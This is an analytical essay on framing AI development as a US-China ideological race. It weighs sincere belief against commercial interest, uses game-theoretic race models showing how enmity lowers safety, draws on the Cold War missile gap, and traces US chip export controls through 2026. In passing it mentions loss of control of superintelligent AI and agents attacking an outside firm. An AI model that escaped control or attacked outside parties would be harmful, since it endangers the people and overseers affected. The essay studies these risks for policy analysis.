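Sincere belief explains some of the early history well. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of computing power as a strategic chokepoint to people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Early papers by Nick Bostrom were an indirect influence. These writers were not selling chips or seeking defence contracts. Biden's officials also seem to have been blunter about China in private than in public, which suggests they were not only looking for a popular slogan, although officials who brief reporters know that their remarks may be printed.

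Commercial interest fits Zuckerberg's history better. In 2016 he jogged round Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government, which had blocked Facebook since 2009. Two years later he warned senators about Chinese competitors. At a 2025 hearing with the former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams, Senator Josh Hawley alleged that the company had built censorship tools for the Communist Party and was willing to give Beijing access to Americans' data. Meta denied her account. Tech Policy Press' *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook's Courtship of China* has the transcript. If the allegations are true, Facebook was ready to work with China's political system while it still hoped for Chinese users.

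People can profit from beliefs they sincerely hold. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if investors accept his forecast of a race, but someone who expected such a race would also make the same investments.

Politicians in both parties invoke competition with China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, cited the AI race to argue against European-style regulation, while Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that falling behind China in AI would mean falling behind everywhere, according to Lawfare. Andreessen has said that when he mentions China, the policymakers he talks to go from wanting regulation to wanting American companies to win (Responsible Statecraft). Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America,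 told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal would get it done.

That is an exaggeration. In 2025 lobbyists and advertisers used the race with China to promote a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The hope of winning votes helps explain why so many people mention China, but not why some emphasise democracy, since a warning about jobs or weapons might have worked as well.

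A better test of belief in the ideological framing is whether people keep to it when it costs them money. In May 2025, two months after its submission on democratic AI, OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi as the first partnership in a programme for countries that wanted to build on "democratic AI". The United Arab Emirates has no political parties, and its rulers jail critics. OpenAI could reasonably argue that an American system there is better than a Chinese one, but that argument concerns power and markets more than democracy.

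Anthropic's record is mixed. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which one of its executives said would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The policy was a sacrifice, though it also made it harder for Chinese rivals to learn from Claude. Two months earlier, Amodei had told staff in a message that WIRED obtained that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although he disliked enriching dictators. He said it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

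The Trump administration has been willing to sell advanced chips to China for a share of the revenue. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* finds this inconsistent with the administration's stated aim of technological leadership. When the administration relaxed chip controls, security experts and officials from Trump's first term wrote to the commerce secretary to object (Phenomenal World, 2025). Those former officials were criticising a president of their own party, which makes their belief in the contest more credible.

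Comparing companies would also help separate belief from commercial interest. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they lose few sales by calling it an authoritarian enemy. Nvidia wants to sell chips there, so it has much more reason to describe a commercial race in which American products should be everywhere. If companies changed their description of the contest whenever they gained or lost Chinese customers, commercial interest would be the better explanation. Internal messages from before a company had anything to gain would be better evidence of belief than public statements, but few are public.

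## Can belief in an ideological race make AI development more dangerous?

Describing AI as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism, sincerely or not, could change how carefully both countries develop it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) gave the first full statement of this worry and considered the risks of race talk separately from the risks of an actual race. The dangers it describes include developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the talk had some basis, since research groups were competing for a few talented people and China had announced its goals for global leadership. But they wanted other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, which would encourage countries to work together.

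### From words to risk

Race talk most directly affects what leaders think they would lose by waiting. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman imagine American leaders who are about to build a superintelligent AI and see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The leaders also see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back, and they consider Chinese control as bad as losing control. So they build, because they prefer a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome to a 20 per cent chance.

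Changing one belief can reverse that decision. Suppose the leaders thought a safe Chinese-led outcome was only 40 per cent as bad as a catastrophe, and that China also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If a catastrophe counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm would be 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 0.092, from holding back and 0.1 from building, so the leaders would narrowly favour waiting.

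Belief in an ideological race can also make people who argue for delay seem disloyal, whereas in a commercial race they may only seem wrong about the market. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman approved work on the bomb three months later. When the commission investigated Oppenheimer in 1954, the charges against him included his opposition to the bomb, and he lost his security clearance.

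A further danger is the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like threats to another, which then responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive AI are hard to tell apart, since the same model can find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it or exploit it. Washington describes its chip controls as protection against the Chinese army, but the controls also hold back Chinese companies, and Beijing calls them an attempt to strangle its industry. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's call for democracies to gain "robust military superiority" gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security.

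The ideological version of the dilemma is harder to escape, because a state can remove missiles that frighten its rival but will not change its form of government to reassure anyone.

Finally, governments can move an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a threat to national survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of international relations called this securitisation in the 1990s. In their account, a leader who convinces an audience of the threat can justify secrecy and emergency measures that people would normally reject. In December 1949, for example, the US government secretly released radioactive iodine from its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, apparently to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. The public learned of the release in 1986.

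*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing would encourage similar secrecy about AI, which would make the risks harder to debate publicly. But security officials can impose precautions too. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without authorisation. Security agencies would probably be good at protecting AI models from thieves, but they might be worse at admitting that one of their own systems had misbehaved.

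### A model of the race

The best-known attempt to turn these worries into mathematics is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their model applies to any teams competing to build the first powerful AI, whether companies or countries. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
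- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser.

The quantity e is enmity, or how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. (In the earlier example of when racing is worth the risk, the value v of a safe Chinese-led outcome is 1 − e.)

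Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up then has a choice:

1. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, so the runner-up can expect s × (1 − e).
2. To win, it has to make up for its lower capability by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. It can then expect almost s − Δ.
3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

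If the leader is more careful than Δ/e, the runner-up will take enough risks to overtake it. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore:

**leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1**

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. It produces these levels of safety:

| Capability lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
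| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

If the lead is 0.2, raising enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.25, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. With enmity still at 0.8, doubling the lead to 0.4 brings safety back to 0.5.

The model therefore supports both sides of the argument about China. Anthropic says that neck-and-neck competition discourages responsible development, and in the model a small lead does leave little room for caution. Its critics say that hostility makes everyone less careful, which is also true in the model. But one policy can affect both the lead and enmity. If tighter chip controls increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, expects tighter controls to undermine cooperation with China on AI safety, although he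 allows that they might be worth it.

The effect also depends on whose enmity changes. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. If the United States leads, how cautious it can be depends on how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be. American hostility to China has no direct effect unless the United States falls behind, but it has an indirect effect if Chinese leaders hear it and become more afraid of losing. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" is a good example because it brings to mind the fate of the Soviet Communist Party.

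The paper does not consider enmity above 1 (a negative v in the earlier example). At that level, a runner-up would prefer certain disaster to its rival's safe victory.

### When teams know less about each other

Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and cites a different version of the same model. In this version each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity. Neither team knows how large the lead is, so a leader cannot choose more safety because its rival is far behind. Enmity also matters less. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts safety by 22 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the teams know each other's capability.

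The next table shows the average chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A larger μ means the outcome depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

| What the teams know | μ = 1, enmity 0.4 | μ = 1, enmity 0.8 | μ = 2, enmity 0.4 | μ = 2, enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
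| Only their own | 52% | 63% | 16% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 35% | 59% | 19% | 35% |

More enmity never reduces the danger. The teams are safest when they know nothing about themselves or each other. If they already know about themselves, also learning about the rival makes them safer when μ is 1 and less safe when μ is 2.

However, the passage Ding quotes is about the number of teams, not the size of a lead. When teams know only their own capability, adding more of them makes disaster more likely if skill matters little and less likely if it matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and skill mattering little (μ = 1), going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. When skill matters a lot (μ = 5), the risk falls from 3 to about 1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. The formula x/(1 + e) would support Ding better, because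 in it a lead that nobody can see does not increase caution.

### Does a bigger lead always help?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and also find that close races are dangerous. In their model, states that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but drastically reduce safety if they turn out to be close. They still find that public information is usually less risky than private information, which makes openness look better than it does in "Racing to the Precipice".

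Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly improves the chance of victory. People who say that the first country to build AGI will win everything are describing such a race. Governments that believe them may act as if the race were decisive even when it is not.

A state that is behind will not always take risks to catch up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), such a state does not use a risky technology before it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or if it is not very capable. China is capable, so this result applies to it only if the rivalry stays moderate.

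A very large lead can also hinder an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because both sides do better by keeping it. But when being ahead brings large rewards, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. This counts against the common view in Washington that a larger lead is always better.

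### Would the rival stop?

*Against racing to AGI* observes that advocates of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same, because racing could bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home.

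An example with numbers adapted from *The Manhattan Trap* shows how much trust a country needs before it holds back. If both countries hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. If its leaders came to value defeating the other political system, so that racing alone was worth 8 to them instead of 2, they would need to see more than a 33 per cent chance. If they valued that victory above 10, they would do better to race even if they were certain the rival would hold back, and the trust dilemma would have become a prisoner's dilemma.

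Beliefs about the rival's character can do similar damage. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. Each thinks its rival may be an irrational type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by changing alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or may race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

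Saying that the Chinese Communist Party will never keep an agreement amounts to calling it the irrational type. That could be true, but if it is false and Washington believes it, two governments that would both prefer to stop could race to disaster. *Racing to Ruin* also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

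There is some evidence that people take more risks when a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. After an opponent chose the unsafe option, a player's odds of doing the same nearly doubled. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result is less certain.

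The researchers had not planned these analyses, and both predictions they registered in advance, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to risk, failed. The experiment supports the claim that fear of a rival spreads risk-taking, but it did not test ideology, so it provides no evidence that political language causes the fear.

### Does a shared danger restrain both sides?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why states may race to deploy a dangerous AI even when the expected result is negative for all of them. If a state expects its rival to deploy the AI anyway, it faces the same catastrophe whoever goes first, so only the prize for being first affects its decision. The paper's remedies are to make whoever causes a disaster bear more of the harm, or to share the prize. Sharing the prize would have much the same effect as lower enmity, since losing would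 hurt less.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic because firms in their model can see a rival slow down and respond. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms only race. When it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader may pause while the follower catches up.

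Stronger rivalry can make a joint slowdown easier to sustain, because the more the firms' progress hurts each other, the less they gain when both race. If the rate of risk is constant once AI has outrun safety research, the level of risk at which they can sustain a slowdown is (1 − g) × (α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed, α is how fast a firm's progress raises its own profits, and β is how fast it lowers the rival's. With g at 0.5 and α at 2, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers that level from 0.5 to 0.25. But β measures lost profits, whereas a government that fears for its political system may not accept any outcome in which its rival keeps up.

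Secrecy makes such a slowdown harder. If firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them, one that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. When risk is in the middle range, a long enough delay makes a joint slowdown impossible. This gives some formal support to the worry about securitisation, because governments that move AI into secret programmes lengthen the delay.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much the prize matters. In the paper's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A common rule for all three would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. Ending the contest for the prize would achieve more than nine-tenths of that reduction in risk. This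 share falls to 69 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent, and it is also smaller if the labs first have to account for the danger they pose to each other.

These figures are illustrations. Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the labs race at the chosen speed, so much of the result follows from that choice. The prize is commercial leadership within an industry. A belief that the winner will decide the world's political system would increase the prize, but nobody has measured by how much.

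### What the models leave out

No one can convert a lead of six or seven months into a value of Δ, or a politician's speech into a value of e. The models can therefore show whether a change would raise or lower the danger, but not whether American policy has already raised it.

"Racing to the Precipice" also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a follower could cause one by releasing a dangerous open-weight model. The paper assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a company whose agents attack an outside firm may lose more time than it saved by skipping them. Most of the models have a single prize or a permanent disaster. If a lead in AI is temporary, as seems likely for now, leaders who know this have less reason to sacrifice safety for it.

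Groups within each country also have different concerns. A Chinese lab may care mainly about customers while the Ministry of State Security worries about hostile foreigners. American engineers may distrust their own executives more than they distrust China. Ideological language could therefore make officials more hostile to the other country but have little effect on the people who decide how much testing a model gets.

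Most of these models also don't allow a player to be wrong about its rival. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a country that overestimates its rival's capability may invest too much in speed and so increase the risk. This has happened before with nuclear missiles.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. US intelligence soon forecast that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States expected to have. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, warned of this "missile gap" in 1958 and again in his 1960 presidential campaign.

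President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy planes. He could not publish them without revealing the flights, so his restraint looked like complacency. The United States was in fact ahead. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped reduce the official estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25, and the true number may have been as low as four.

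The mistaken belief had consequences both before and after it was corrected. In December 1957 NATO agreed to station American medium-range missiles in Europe. The Jupiter missiles sent to Italy and Turkey stood above ground, where an attacker could easily destroy them, so they were most useful for striking first. Americans saw them as a way to make up for a Soviet advantage, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, considered them a threat on his border. They were one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962, which led to a crisis that brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Kennedy ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove the Jupiters from Turkey.

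The United States also kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

Ideology was only part of the cause. Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles, and the US Air Force, which would operate most of the American ones, gave the highest estimates of Soviet numbers. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so he might have sent missiles there anyway. But early American estimates relied heavily on how many missiles Soviet factories could make, because nobody could count the actual missiles. People who already believed that communism aimed to dominate the world could more easily assume that the Soviet Union was building as many as it could.

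The case also qualifies the claim in "Racing to the Precipice" that teams are safest when they know nothing. In that model, the teams' ignorance is unbiased because they know how capabilities are distributed, even when they do not know their own. American ignorance in the 1950s was biased towards fear, and better information corrected the error but did not stop the build-up.

A mistake of this size about AI models seems less likely, because anyone can test the ones that Chinese companies release. It would be easier to misjudge a secret government project or how China would use a lead. Satellite images let analysts count Soviet missiles but not determine what Khrushchev would have done with 500 of them.

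## Has the framing changed American decisions on selling chips to China?

Belief in a missile gap changed what the United States built, but it is harder to say whether framing AI as a contest between political systems has changed any American decision. A framing drives a decision if officials would have decided differently without it. If they use the same language to defend opposite choices, it is more likely to be a justification for those choices than a cause of them.

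Export controls on AI chips are a good test of whether the framing has changed American decisions, because the US government has tightened and loosened them several times while promising throughout to stay ahead of China.

| Date | American decision | Chinese access to American chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them | Less |
| October 2023 | Wider controls, covering chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China | Less |
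| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | Less |
| July and August 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | More |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200, with a 25 per cent tariff | More |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Less |

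### The controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. BIS also restricted sales of machines for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce such chips.

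The official reasons were mainly military. BIS said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military planning. It also mentioned human rights abuses, the closest it came to an argument about political systems.

Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

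According to Transformer, the officials behind the controls included Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both took technology posts in the White House. In a 2020 paper, Buchanan had described data, algorithms and computing power as the three ingredients of AI, and export controls as a way to limit computing power.

Transformer attributes the policy partly to fear that AGI would produce a permanent winner, but it reports that this fear spread in the administration after ChatGPT's release, which came nearly eight weeks after the controls. The designers of the controls may have shared the fear earlier, but there is little public evidence of what they expected in 2022. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that powerful AI would arrive during Trump's term, but by then he was working for Anthropic and had seen three more years of AI progress.

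The United States could have adopted much the same controls to slow China's military modernisation. In April 2021 the Commerce Department had already blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organisations for supporting the army and its weapons programmes. An army can evade such lists by buying through ordinary companies, so a ban on sales to the whole country was a natural next step. Even the technical limits fit both explanations, since fast links between chips are useful for training large AI models and for simulating nuclear explosions.

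Neither explanation requires China to be authoritarian. Japan, a democracy and an ally, overtook the United States in memory chips in the 1980s. Washington responded with tariffs and a deal on market share, but did not ban sales of chipmaking machines to Japan. But Japan posed no military threat, so the comparison cannot show whether its political system or its peaceful intentions made the difference.

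### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia responded by designing chips that the rules allowed. Its H800 had the same computing speed as the H100 but slower links between chips, and DeepSeek used it to train the V3 model. After BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023, Nvidia produced the H20, which computes much more slowly but has plenty of fast memory, so it runs trained models well.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president, the administration promised to grant them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip in the trade talks with China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese magnets. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from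 such sales. These terms suggest that the administration did not see the H20 as a threat to democracy.

Lutnick also gave a strategic reason, saying that China would not get even America's third-best chip and that selling it enough of a weaker one would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, 15 per cent of which is $7.5 million.

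In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200. It computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. On the day of his announcement, the Justice Department publicised a case against smugglers of H100s and H200s. A federal prosecutor in Texas said that the country that controlled such chips would control AI and therefore the future.

BIS put Trump's decision into effect in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

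- China and Macau can receive no more than half the quantity that American customers buy for use at home.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Chinese buyers must screen their own customers.
- The chips, which are made in Taiwan, incur a 25 per cent tariff when they pass through the United States on the way to China.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips take this detour.

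For months hardly any chips reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified on 14 July 2026 that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing let in the first deliveries, though most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from Hopper, the H200's generation.

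Washington had approved far more. By 11 May, it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report. Brian Mast, a Republican, released the licensing data in November through the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former official, called that share "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

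Other reporting also suggests that the national security reviews were weak. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* recounts that the *New York Times* visited the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building.

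Nobody has published the number of chips that reached the mainland. If an H200 costs about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would be roughly 80,000 chips, with about as much computing power as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Reuters reported that another 600,000 or so were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. Those would be worth about $18 billion, so Nvidia had presumably not yet counted most of them as sales.

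### Two plans for winning the same race

Officials who favoured selling the H200 and their critics both said they were protecting America's lead. Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Caputo and Curi (2026) say in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling less powerful chips would keep China dependent on the United States and stop it from developing its own.

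Chhabra shares that goal but reaches the opposite conclusion. He told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor that could let China close the gap, and the one America could best control. He expected people to look back on relaxed controls as a mistake comparable to admitting China to the World Trade Organization. In his view, the party wants other countries to depend on Chinese technology and will tolerate foreign chips only until China can replace them. Both Nvidia and Anthropic have a financial interest in the policy, since Nvidia makes money on each chip it sells to China and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

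Part of the disagreement is about what holds Huawei back. It seems to be short of factories and memory, in which case it will sell everything it makes anyway, and H200s will add to China's compute. If it instead struggles to find customers, each H200 that reaches China takes a sale from it and leaves it less money to improve. The dependence argument is more convincing for software. Engineers who write for Nvidia's CUDA platform have to redo some of their work to use Huawei's chips, so many would rather not switch. But Beijing can make them switch by keeping Nvidia's chips out, as it largely did with the H20 and then the H200.

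The two camps also disagree about how large America's lead should be. Trump never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell China its Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and the H200 is two generations behind the company's newest family, Rubin. In November 2026 he suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, when those chips are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). This is close to the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan had abandoned. Chhabra still wants as large a lead as possible, and uses almost the same words as Sullivan to say so.

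### The Megaspeed scandal and the November rule

The latest tightening followed a spy scandal. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Six unnamed sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump had approved action against such companies in May, in August and on 5 November, but that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted each time. Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about the delay and did not immediately comment on the rest of the account.

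Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. China denies that she was a spy. Three days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on renting chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

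Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts in several data centres, if the data centres do not share work.

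The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS added these countries because of the risk of diversion. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies, so form of government does not explain why BIS added at least those two.

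Trade with China continued to limit how far Washington would go. Trump flew to Shenzhen that week to meet Xi. Asked about the divisions in his administration, he told reporters that he did not think it wise to insult China just before arriving. China could also threaten American supplies of gallium, germanium and antimony, because its suspension of a ban on selling them to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month. Xi also had reason to stay on good terms with Trump personally. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero calls Trump his "best option" for stopping further controls.

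On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Three days later Bessent, who had pushed for the rental rule, said sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. Trump then persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed the day after the company announced his return, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

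At the start of December, the January rule on the H200 was therefore still in force, although Nvidia was not using it. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

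### What the controls did to Chinese AI

The United States has far more compute than China partly because its companies invest much more, so export controls explain only some of the gap. But Chinese labs have repeatedly said that they are short of chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it said the model had narrower knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. A month later Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. These statements are fairly credible because companies don't usually like to advertise a weakness, though a lab might do so in the hope of getting help from the state.

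The gap in chip production is large too. Chhabra estimated in 2025 that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made probably a hundred times as many of them. He cites Kessler's testimony that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. American companies sold several million, so the hundredfold figure seems more plausible for total computing power than for the number of chips. The H200 and AMD approvals would have given China more than four times as many chips as Kessler expected Huawei to make in a year. If those chips had doubled the compute of Chinese labs, they would have cut the American lead by a little over three months, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of how much compute matters.

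Chinese companies have found ways round the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. More recently, some of Nvidia's B300 chips, a Blackwell model that it cannot legally sell to China, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Renting remote access to chips is easier than smuggling them and was mostly legal until November, so the controls restricted Chinese labs much less than their written terms suggest.

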